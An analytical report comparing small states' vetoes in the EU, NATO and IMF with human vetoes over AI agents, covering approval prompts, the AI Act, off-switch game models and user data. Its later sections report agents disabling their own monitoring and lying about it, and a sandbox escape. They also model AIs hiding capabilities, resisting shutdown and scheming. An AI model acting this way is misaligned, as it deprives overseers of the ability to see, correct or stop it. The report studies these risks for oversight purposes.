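Going round the veto had modest drawbacks for the 25 states. Their treaty could not override EU law, and they could use the common institutions only if Britain did not object. They also promised to bring the treaty's contents into EU law within five years, but missed that deadline.

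### Finding another legal basis

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in EU territory. They were worth about €210 billion, and most were held at Euroclear, a financial company in Belgium. The freeze was part of the EU's foreign policy, and all 27 governments had to renew it every six months. Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by withholding consent once.

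On 12 December 2025 the others removed that possibility by using Article 122 of one of the EU's treaties, which allows the Council to adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. The Commission had made its proposal only nine days earlier. Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

The governments therefore had to present the freeze as economic policy. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) sets out their argument. In the median member state, economic growth in 2022 and 2023 had been 1.9 percentage points a year lower than forecast, and governments had spent more than €365 billion cushioning the effects of high energy prices. The governments argued that if Russia got its money back, it would spend it on the war and on sabotage within the EU, which would damage European economies further.

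Under the regulation, the freeze also continues if governments fail to agree. Previously, one state could have ended it by refusing to renew it. The ban on transfers now lasts until Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Even then, the Commission has to propose lifting the ban and a qualified majority has to agree, so a blocking minority can keep it in place.

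Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the decision unlawful. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the measure is still mainly foreign policy, so the Council had no power to adopt it by majority. The Council's economic evidence is substantial, but almost any serious foreign crisis affects the economy. If such effects are enough to justify majority voting, governments could use Article 122 to avoid unanimity in many other cases.

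Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's courts, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Valentin Kreilinger, a political scientist at the Swedish research institute SIEPS, expects that if the judges annulled the regulation, they would probably leave its effects in place. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) also describes political drawbacks. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly declared that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Their concern was reasonable, since the Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 between 2010 and 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023 alone.

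An outvoted government can't count on the courts in such cases. In 2024 the other member states decided to spend profits from frozen Russian assets on weapons for Ukraine, and treated Hungary as having no vote because it was not contributing to the fund concerned. Hungary sued, but in September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over political and strategic choices in foreign policy, Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés* reports.

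Kreilinger warned that Hungary might retaliate by vetoing decisions that still required unanimity. A few months later, Hungary blocked the €90 billion loan to Ukraine. It cited the dispute over the Druzhba pipeline, so this is weak evidence of retaliation. But it shows that the majority still needed Hungary's consent. They could keep Russia's money frozen without it, but they could not change the EU's budget rules to guarantee the loan.

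### Taking over in an emergency

Stronger members may be able to get round a veto without a new treaty or legal basis by influencing a decision before it reaches a vote. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international organisations work under two sets of rules. In ordinary times, members follow the formal procedures and weaker states have real influence. When a leading state cares intensely about a decision, informal rules let it take control. A leading state will accept fewer votes than its power could get it because it doesn't expect to need them when the stakes are high.

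Weaker states can accept this too, as long as takeovers are rare. Suppose a weak state gains 1 from each decision made under the formal rules and loses 4 from each one that the leading state takes over. If the leading state takes over one decision in ten, the weak state gains 9 and loses 4, for a net gain of 5. With two takeovers it breaks even, and with three it would do better to leave. A leading state that wants to keep its partners therefore has to take over only the few decisions it values most.

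The IMF's 1995 loan to Mexico was one such intervention. Mexico had devalued its currency in December 1994 and was close to default. President Clinton asked Congress to guarantee $40 billion of loans, but by the end of January Congress was clearly not going to agree. The IMF had been preparing a $7.8 billion loan. After talks with the US Treasury, the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, raised the figure to $17.8 billion, then the largest loan in the IMF's history. On 31 January Clinton announced the rescue, which also included $20 billion of American money, and the IMF's board approved its part the next day.

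Germany, Britain and several other European members abstained, partly in protest at how little notice they had received. The United States had less than a fifth of the votes, fewer than the European Union countries combined. But with markets in panic, a government that voted against the loan would have risked being blamed for a collapse. Camdessus may also have thought the larger loan was right, so the case does not prove that he was following American orders.

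Stone's statistical evidence covers many more loans. In a 2008 article on IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002, he found that the IMF usually had considerable freedom to set conditions, but that the United States intervened to limit them when a country important to it was in serious trouble. In a 2004 article on Africa, he found that the IMF enforced its conditions less strictly on countries with influence over the United States, France or Britain, suspending their loans for shorter periods when they broke the conditions.

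These are correlations, and countries that receive much American aid may differ from others in ways that affect how the IMF treats them. However, general favouritism would not easily explain why American influence appears mainly in crises. The evidence is also about weighted votes, since most IMF members have no veto. It applies to vetoes to the extent that a government may be afraid to use one when it has only a day to decide in an emergency.

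### Do vetoes fail when they matter most?

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, an early review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*, Randall Schweller (2001) praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubted its central idea, that institutions can restrain a leading state.

Charles Glaser, another realist, has developed the objection. He accepts that breaking an agreement hurts a powerful state, because others may trust it less afterwards. But when enough is at stake, the state can gain much more than it loses, especially since governments tend to care more about the present than the future. Weak states most need protection when the stakes are this high, as in a major war or a crippling trade war, so Glaser concludes that binding fails when it would be most valuable.

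Glaser's best evidence is what Britain and France did after 1945. They could have relied on European institutions to restrain a recovering West Germany, but they thought these would be too weak and wanted American power in Europe as well. Glaser thinks weaker states ally with a stronger one because they fear another state more, have no better option, or have reason to believe the stronger state means them no harm. He argues that the western Europeans accepted American troops because the United States was a democracy with a history of staying out of European security affairs, an explanation in which voting rights play little part.

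A veto can still be useful if stronger members can sometimes get round it. A stronger state will override a veto only if it gains more than it loses by doing so, and getting round a veto can take time, create legal uncertainty and damage goodwill. Suppose ten disputes arise in which the stronger state would gain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 by getting its way, and the weaker state would lose out each time. If the stronger state loses 5.5 whenever it gets round the veto, the veto holds in the five smallest disputes and fails in the five largest.

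The veto then works in half the disputes, but it protects only 15 of the 55 points at stake (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 27%. Glaser is right about the largest disputes, and a state that mainly fears invasion should take little comfort from a veto that works in the other five. A state that mostly expects disputes over budgets, standards and subsidies has better reason to value its veto.

The EU's experience with the frozen assets partly supports this reply. Article 122 was available in 2022, yet governments sought Hungary's consent every six months for more than three years before using it. They may have wanted to avoid the legal and political consequences, or they may have seen no need because Hungary had agreed to renew the freeze each time. In the 2003 dispute over Turkey, NATO got round the veto in only days, but Germany and Belgium still obtained a narrower decision.

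### When the strong become weaker

States that once won most votes can also turn to vetoes and exit rights when they begin to lose. Daßler and colleagues argue that as Western countries lose voting shares and find it harder to win majorities, they make more use of these safeguards, which were meant for weak states, and misuse them to extort concessions or sabotage an organisation's work.

States can get round a strong member's veto too. In the WTO, the United States used the consensus rule to block the appointment of judges to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. The European Union and a group of other members then set up a substitute for disputes among themselves, though it does not bind the United States.

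Stronger members have also used exit rights. According to an earlier paper by Daßler and colleagues, the eastern European countries that were about to join the EU successfully demanded a right to leave, as protection against later changes in policy. Britain, one of the largest members, was the first to use it. The World Health Organization's constitution has no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, and left in January 2026.

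It is less clear whether exit clauses make organisations less stable. The earlier paper warned that they might lead to more departures in the long run. Daßler and colleagues have since reported that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely, and that vetoes have helped keep dissatisfied members inside. The researchers suggest giving both declining and rising powers special vetoes or senior posts, while making it harder for powerful members to leave. This might keep the United States and China in the same organisation, but weaker members would face more vetoes.

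### When a veto has force

A veto is strongest when the other members need the objector to take part. The EU's decisions about Russia's frozen money in December 2025 show that a member's power to block a plan can depend little on its formal rights. Hungary had a veto over renewing the freeze, but the others didn't need its help to keep the money in Belgium, and they found a way to proceed without it. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, argued that a majority could approve lending the money to Ukraine under Article 122, which would have left Belgium without a formal veto. But Euroclear, which held the money in Belgium, would have had to hand it over, and Belgium feared it would have to pay if Russia won in court. A week after extending the freeze, EU leaders dropped the plan and agreed to borrow money for Ukraine instead.

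For a veto to reassure a weaker member, getting round it must also be slow or difficult. Britain blocked a change to the EU treaties in 2011, but the other members had drafted a separate treaty within a week. Turkey could demand much more in return for approving Sweden's membership of NATO because the alliance had no other way to admit a member. The October 2026 proposals for majority voting on sanctions could be adopted only with every government's consent, so they threaten a small state's veto less than another quick use of Article 122 would.

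Finally, other states have to be able to see when a veto has been overridden or evaded. The Council published its regulation on Russia's assets, which let Hungary denounce it, lawyers dispute it, and four other governments try to stop it from becoming a precedent. An informal takeover is harder to resist because the members affected may learn of it only when the decision is nearly made. In 1995 the European members of the IMF had plenty of votes, but one day was too little time to organise them. A small state negotiating its rights should therefore ask for a minimum notice period and access to drafts as well as a veto.

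## What is a human veto over an AI's actions, and how well does it work now?

A human veto point is a step where an AI system needs a person's approval to continue, or where a person can stop it. Veto points matter most for AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. An agent can delete a database by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it.

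### Who can stop an AI, and when

The narrowest form of veto is approval before an action. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the US company Anthropic, asks for its user's approval before each action and waits for an answer, unless the user changes the settings.

When people have a right to interrupt an AI agent, it keeps working until someone stops it, much as a NATO proposal under the silence procedure passes unless an ally objects. This suits work that people can undo, such as deleting a line of code, better than work they can't, such as emailing a customer.

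Shutdown ends the system's work altogether. A user can close a session, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. A developer that has published a model can't switch off the copies other people run.

People can also refuse to deploy a system at all. A developer can withhold it, a customer can decline to use it, and a regulator can ban a whole category of uses. The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

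| Form of veto | Who usually holds it today | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The user | The agent waits |
| Interruption | The user, or the organisation using the system | The agent carries on |
| Shutdown | The user for one session, the company running the model for everyone | The system keeps running |
| Refusal to deploy | The developer, the customer or a regulator | The system stays unused until a developer releases it and a customer adopts it |

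In the EU and NATO, a state that fears harm holds its own veto, but people who fear harm from an AI often depend on someone else to use a veto for them. For example, if an employer uses software to sort job applications, the employer's staff can overrule the software, but the applicants can't.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the AI Act will make some of these vetoes compulsory for "high-risk" systems. The category includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams, assesses loan applications or helps run critical infrastructure.

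The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

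The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, similar to the two keys for the Thor missiles. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

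Article 14 does not yet apply because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring and exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules.

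The delay came partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. In the meantime, an employer can buy CV-sorting software without a stop button, unless another law requires one.

### The off-switch game

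A stop button works only if the AI doesn't interfere with it. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Later researchers pointed out that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

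In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead asked when an AI would prefer to leave humans in control of the switch.

In their game, the AI's goal is to do what is best for one human, but it is unsure whether a certain action would be good for her. She knows whether it would, but she cannot write down all her preferences in advance. The AI moves first and can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

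Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for her decision and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

The AI in the game does better by waiting for the human's decision, because that decision gives it information it lacks. If she stops it, the action would have harmed her, which the AI aims to avoid, so it has nothing to gain by overriding her. A stronger state has a different reason for restraint. It respects a veto when overriding it would do the state more harm than good.

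### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6 − 6e, and lets a bad one through with probability e, which contributes −4e. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e in total, which is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

The threshold depends on how confident the AI is. If it thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking the human is worth 10p − 10e, where e is her chance of error. Asking is better when e is less than 1 − p, meaning she is less likely to be wrong than the AI would be by acting. An AI that is 90% confident should ask only if she errs less than 10% of the time. An AI that is certain gets 10 by acting and 10 − 10e by asking, so it never gains by asking and loses whenever e is above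 zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an AI should sometimes act without asking for human approval. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

They model human error by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If an action is worth U to the human, she chooses wrongly with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she is wrong 12% of the time about an action worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time about one worth 1 or −1. The assumption that higher stakes reduce mistakes is optimistic, because important decisions can also be hard. For example, a user who would never let an agent delete her photographs may not recognise the line of code that would delete them.

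The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she blocks a good action with probability g and allows a bad one with probability f, waiting is worth 6 − 6g − 4f. If she approves everything, g is 0 and f is 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The AI then has no reason to avoid her review, even though it protects nobody.

### What later work changed

The original analysis assumed, among other things, that the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which chance picks the action's value and only the human learns it. This lets researchers work out the AI's best move for other beliefs and other patterns of human error.

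A more serious problem arises if the AI starts with the wrong beliefs, as Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Suppose the action in the example has a 60% chance of being good, but the AI's designers have made it believe the chance is 95%. If the human errs 10% of the time, the AI values acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, so it acts without waiting. At the true 60%, acting is worth only 2 and waiting is worth 5. An overconfident AI can therefore bypass its user even when it is trying to help her.

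*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds an earlier step in which the human communicates her preferences and the AI estimates them with a machine-learning model. The AI never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper therefore recommends against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty. But uncertainty is not enough by itself, because in the example above an uncertain AI still acts alone when e is above 0.4.

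The human may also know less than the AI about the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues modeled a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation, and found that avoiding shutdown is sometimes the AI's best choice even if the human is perfectly rational. For instance, an agent might have test results showing that an update is safe, while its user can't see them and would sensibly refuse the update.

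All these models assume that the AI wants only what is good for the human. Companies can't yet guarantee this in the agents they sell. They train these agents on examples and feedback, and generally don't build them to calculate the value of asking a human. They also add software that holds back certain actions until someone approves. How well these vetoes work depends heavily on how people respond when the software asks for approval.

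### How people use the right to approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with its models, both in Claude Code and in other companies' products. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from checking every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

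That is plausible, but the data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who completed 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

Most interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped on its own, it usually did so to offer a choice of approaches or collect information, and only 11% of its stops were to get approval. These figures show how people steer their agents but provide little evidence of how often anyone stops a dangerous action.

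People were less involved in harder work. In the other companies' products, a human played some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both numbers are probably too high, because Anthropic classified the actions using its own model, Claude, which sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which suggests that human reviewers could use their time better by concentrating on those. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions takes eight that nobody can undo. At two minutes per action, a reviewer would need 33 hours to check all 1,000 but only 16 minutes to check those eight. However, it is difficult to identify the right eight, and a series of small steps that are each easy to reverse can add up to something irreversible.

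Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Still, its recommendation that rules focus on whether people can monitor and intervene is close to what Article 14 already requires.

### Reviewers who agree too easily

Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, according to *the human in the loop illusion* in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if that share were harmless. Researchers can learn more by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

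In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Half of the doctors got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on average and the second about 73%. The errors affected the diagnoses even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had the expertise to judge it. The trial was small, and the doctors worked from written cases, without a patient who might have made them reconsider.

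Hiring experiments show a similar problem in a field that Article 14 will cover. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. Participants who worked alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of each race at equal rates, but those who saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured a particular race chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Every participant could have overruled the AI, so a formal right to override was not enough to protect the candidates. However, the participants were not filling real jobs, and an actual manager might take more care or have less time.

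The way software asks for a decision can make people more likely to approve an AI's mistakes. Jacob Beck and colleagues ran an experiment in 2025 in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. Requiring some of them to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. A permission request has the same imbalance if "yes" takes one click and "no" means working out what the agent should do instead.

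One response is to ask people for approval less often. Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which an automatic check approves many actions in the user's place. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2026 that this was better than constant requests because "confirmation fatigue is real", though he noted that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. That is an improvement only if a tired user would have let through more of the same actions. Auto mode also moves much of the veto from the user to the automatic check. The user still decides whether to trust the check, but no longer sees most of what it allows.

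### Losing sight of what the agent does

People can veto an AI's action only if they know about it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. Both agents were doing routine technical work and considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place.

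OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents had not asked anyone for permission, so they had not defied a refusal. In the off-switch game, the human knows what the AI proposes to do, and the AI either waits for her or bypasses her. These agents, by contrast, reduced what people could find out, and the false denial made the user less likely to check. OpenAI did discover both cases, though, and two cases can't show how common this behaviour is.

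The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has broader evidence from testing advanced models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had warned in May that this might happen. Its report, summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew partly on 25 expert interviews.

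The overseer in such cases is often another AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. This reasoning is becoming less useful because models increasingly solve hard problems without it. The findings cover how well monitors can detect bad behaviour, not how often agents behave badly in ordinary use.

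Poorer monitoring makes a human veto less valuable, even if the stop button still works. In the example, acting at once is worth 2, and waiting for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5. If she sees less of what the agent is doing and her error rate rises to 30%, waiting is worth only 3, so the benefit of asking her falls from 3 to 1.

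## Could a human veto still reassure people if the AI were the stronger party?

Today's AI agents run on computers that people own, so people can impose a veto without the agent's consent. The harder case is an AI that could get its way without people's approval. People would then be like a small state next to a large one, relying on a right they had secured earlier.

### AI as a rising power

A few scholars have applied theories about rising states to AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a model in which two sides fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. He expects both problems to arise between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and can grow suddenly. An AI that accepts terms this year may be strong enough to reject them next year, which is the problem Eilstrup-Sangiovanni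 describes between declining and rising states.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He argues that if one side were far stronger, it would lose so little from conflict that the model would no longer apply, just as it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks instead whether a peaceful bargain with a much more capable AI would leave people better off than they were before AI. Mohseni treats AI systems as if they had goals, because they behave that way, and makes no claim about their inner experience.

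Neither argument is based on the vetoes that small states hold in the EU and NATO, so this report's comparison with those vetoes is an analogy rather than an established finding.

### Accepting a veto while it is cheap

The best case for a human veto follows Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's advice to bind a rising state before it is strong. A developer would build vetoes into its AI now, while the AI gives up little by obeying them. Over the following years, people would increase what the AI stood to lose by ignoring them. For example, several organisations might each control part of the computing power the AI uses, and courts might protect an AI's property only if it obeyed their rulings. By the time the AI was strong enough to break free, it would lose too much by doing so.

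Mohseni explains why an AI might benefit from this too. In a two-period model, people can stop developing more capable AI after the first period. Suppose people and the AI each get 5 now, but a stronger AI would later take 15 and leave people 2. People would stop development to keep their 5, even though the total would have risen from 10 to 17. If the AI could bind itself in advance to leave them 6, it would keep 11 and both sides would gain.

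The binding has to work against an AI that may later be clever enough to defeat it, and its terms depend on how strong each side is when they agree on them. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while people can still stop AI development.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of device for holding a party to its word. A "soft" device changes what the party gains from breaking its word, such as by adding a penalty, while a "hard" device removes the option. The EU relies mostly on soft devices, since a government can still disobey a court ruling. The two-key system for the Thor missiles was a hard device. Engineers can often use hard devices with AI, for instance by never giving an agent the password to a bank account. This works regardless of the AI's goals, unless the AI finds another way to get the money.

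### Does the AI need people?

A state's veto is most effective when the others need that state to take part, when bypassing the veto is slow or difficult, and when everyone can see a breach. Human vetoes over AI currently meet the first of these conditions best, because AI systems depend on people to make chips, generate electricity, and build and repair data centres.

A person who only approves an AI agent's actions does not supply anything the agent needs to operate. Her position is like Hungary's when the EU wanted to keep Russia's money frozen. The rules require her consent, but the work could continue without it. A company that runs a data centre is more like Belgium, where the money was held. A veto is therefore stronger if its holder also controls something the AI needs.

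Mohseni models this dependence by having people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about people will give them a share only if it would lose more by refusing. Refusing could reduce its output because it needs their work, or because they can damage it if bargaining fails.

Suppose people need 30% of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 40% of its output without them, a bargain that gives them 30% is possible. If automation reduces that loss to 20%, the bargain is possible only if people can also do enough damage to make up the difference. Damage equal to 15% of the AI's output would be enough, because it would bring the total loss to 35%. But if the AI then becomes ten times as productive and people can do no more damage than before, that damage would equal only 1.5% of its output, and the total would fall to 21.5%, below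 the 30% people need.

A fixed penalty for ignoring a veto would lose its force in the same way. To keep deterring the AI, the penalty would have to grow with what the AI could gain.

In the model, Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent of people, but accepts that this may not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. People might also be safe without a veto if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Mohseni agrees, but argues that an AI with open-ended goals would compete with people for land, energy and materials.

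Dependence also protects only those who control what the AI needs. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, and in Mohseni's model each ends up with no more than it would get if bargaining failed. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops cross the country, so they invaded Iraq from Kuwait instead. If one country closed its data centres to an AI, another might offer to host it.

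A single company or government that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the most advanced chips, could enforce its veto over the AI. Everyone else would then have to trust that company or government, and might need a say over it as much as over the AI.

### Could people stop a breach, or even notice one?

An AI could get round a human veto very quickly. In 2011 the other EU governments took a week to draft a treaty without Britain, but a software agent can change a permission setting in seconds. This matters because a veto often helps a weaker party by giving it time to find allies or negotiate.

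Breaking out can still have bad consequences for today's AI systems. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI could respond because it had noticed the escape and still controlled the computers.

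People may find it harder in future to notice when an AI breaches a human veto. The EU published its decision on Russia's assets, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute has found that advanced models are increasingly hard to monitor.

An AI might also have a reason to hide how capable it is. Suppose people would stop any highly capable AI they knew about, continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and tests detect concealment 70% of the time. Hiding its abilities then gives the AI a 30% chance of continuing, an expected gain of 3, so it will hide them if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 3. In Mohseni's model, this holds as long as highly capable AIs are not too common.

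Even an AI with good goals might hide its abilities, because it could expect to do more good if people let it continue, so concealment would not prove bad intent. Mohseni recommends against deciding whether to stop an AI based on its capability alone, because such a rule rewards concealment.

### Where the comparison with Europe breaks down

People write the rules for AI first, which gives them a better start than small European states such as Belgium and Luxembourg, which had to ask stronger states for their rights. But most of the people writing those rules work for a few companies. Everyone else is closer to the position of a small state before it joins a union or alliance, when it still has some power to insist on terms.

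A human veto can also threaten the AI much more than a state's veto threatens its partners. Luxembourg can block an EU tax law, but it cannot abolish Germany or change what Germans want. People can switch an AI off or retrain it to pursue different goals.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the power to switch off or reprogram an AI as a source of conflict. The law treats AI systems as company property, and a company has good reason to use this power on one whose goals only partly match its own. An AI that expects this has good reason to resist. In the paper's model, each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with further punishment achieves little, because it already expects people to switch it off.

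If they are right, an AI might tolerate a veto over particular actions, such as spending money or releasing software, more readily than a general right to shut it down. But the narrower veto would protect people less.

A developer may be able to train an AI not to want to override people, whereas France could not change Germany's aims in 1950. But the same techniques can remove that restraint, and someone who steals a copy of the AI could use them. An agreement with one version of an AI also may not bind the next. A new government inherits its country's treaties and the officials who apply them, while a new AI model inherits only what its developers build into it.

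Copying an AI causes another problem, because the versions that spread most may not be the ones that respect people. Suppose well-behaved versions leave 20% of their resources to people, while badly behaved versions keep everything. If monitors catch half of the badly behaved versions and take away 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% they keep by not sharing, so in Mohseni's model the badly behaved versions spread. If monitors catch 80%, the expected penalty rises to 24% and the badly behaved versions die out.

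If the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as bad behaviour spreads. In this example, badly behaved versions take over once they exceed about 17% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside that population. The result depends on the assumption that versions with more resources multiply faster, which developers might prevent by choosing which versions to copy.

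Reviewers may also fail to understand what they are approving. A finance minister from a small state can ask officials what a proposed tax would do, but a person reviewing the work of a far more capable AI may have nobody to ask except another AI. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that even with perfectly aligned AI (AI that shares human goals), "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

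Finally, if others ignore a European state's rights, it can usually appeal to a court or look for allies. People could turn to governments or other AIs, but these could do little against an AI stronger than all of them together. Mohseni argues that laws would protect people then only if something could still enforce them. If the enforcer were another AI, people would face the same problem again, because they would depend on that AI's goals.

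### What does accepting a veto prove?

A veto can reassure people by preventing an AI from doing harm. An AI's willingness to accept one might also reassure them about its intentions, but only if an AI with bad intentions would probably refuse.

Suppose people think an AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. An aligned AI always accepts the veto. A misaligned one accepts it 95% of the time while it is weak, because its developer would otherwise retrain or replace it. After seeing the AI accept, people should raise their estimate only from 50% to 51% (0.5 ÷ 0.975). If a misaligned AI would accept only 20% of the time, they should raise it to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6).

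An AI's refusal to accept a human veto would be more informative than its acceptance. Refusal would be a reason for suspicion, as it is when a stronger state denies its partners the right to leave, although a well-meaning AI might also refuse because it was overconfident.

A misaligned AI that was still weak would probably accept monitoring, an off switch and a requirement to ask for approval, if it expected to escape them once it was stronger. It would have more reason to resist demands that weakened its later position, such as revealing security flaws it had found or giving people permanent control of essential hardware. People could therefore learn more about its intentions from how it responded to those demands. Complying with them would also constrain it more, so people would have less need to know its intentions.

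### Deals with an AI that is still weak

A developer could also offer a misaligned AI compensation for cooperating. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, considers deals with "schemers", AIs that secretly pursue goals against their developers' wishes, when they are too weak to take over. One of the co-authors, Buck (2025), wrote in *Linkpost* that AIs powerful enough to take over "probably won't want to accept this kind of deal".

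A weak scheming AI has poor alternatives to a deal with people, who can make it an offer now. It has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model that may have different goals. It could help that successor take over and hope for a reward, but the successor does not exist yet and cannot promise one.

Under the proposed deal, the developer would donate money to a foundation for the AI to use in any harmless way it chose. In return, the AI would reveal how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in reserve until people have better tools for checking whether the AI did what it agreed to do.

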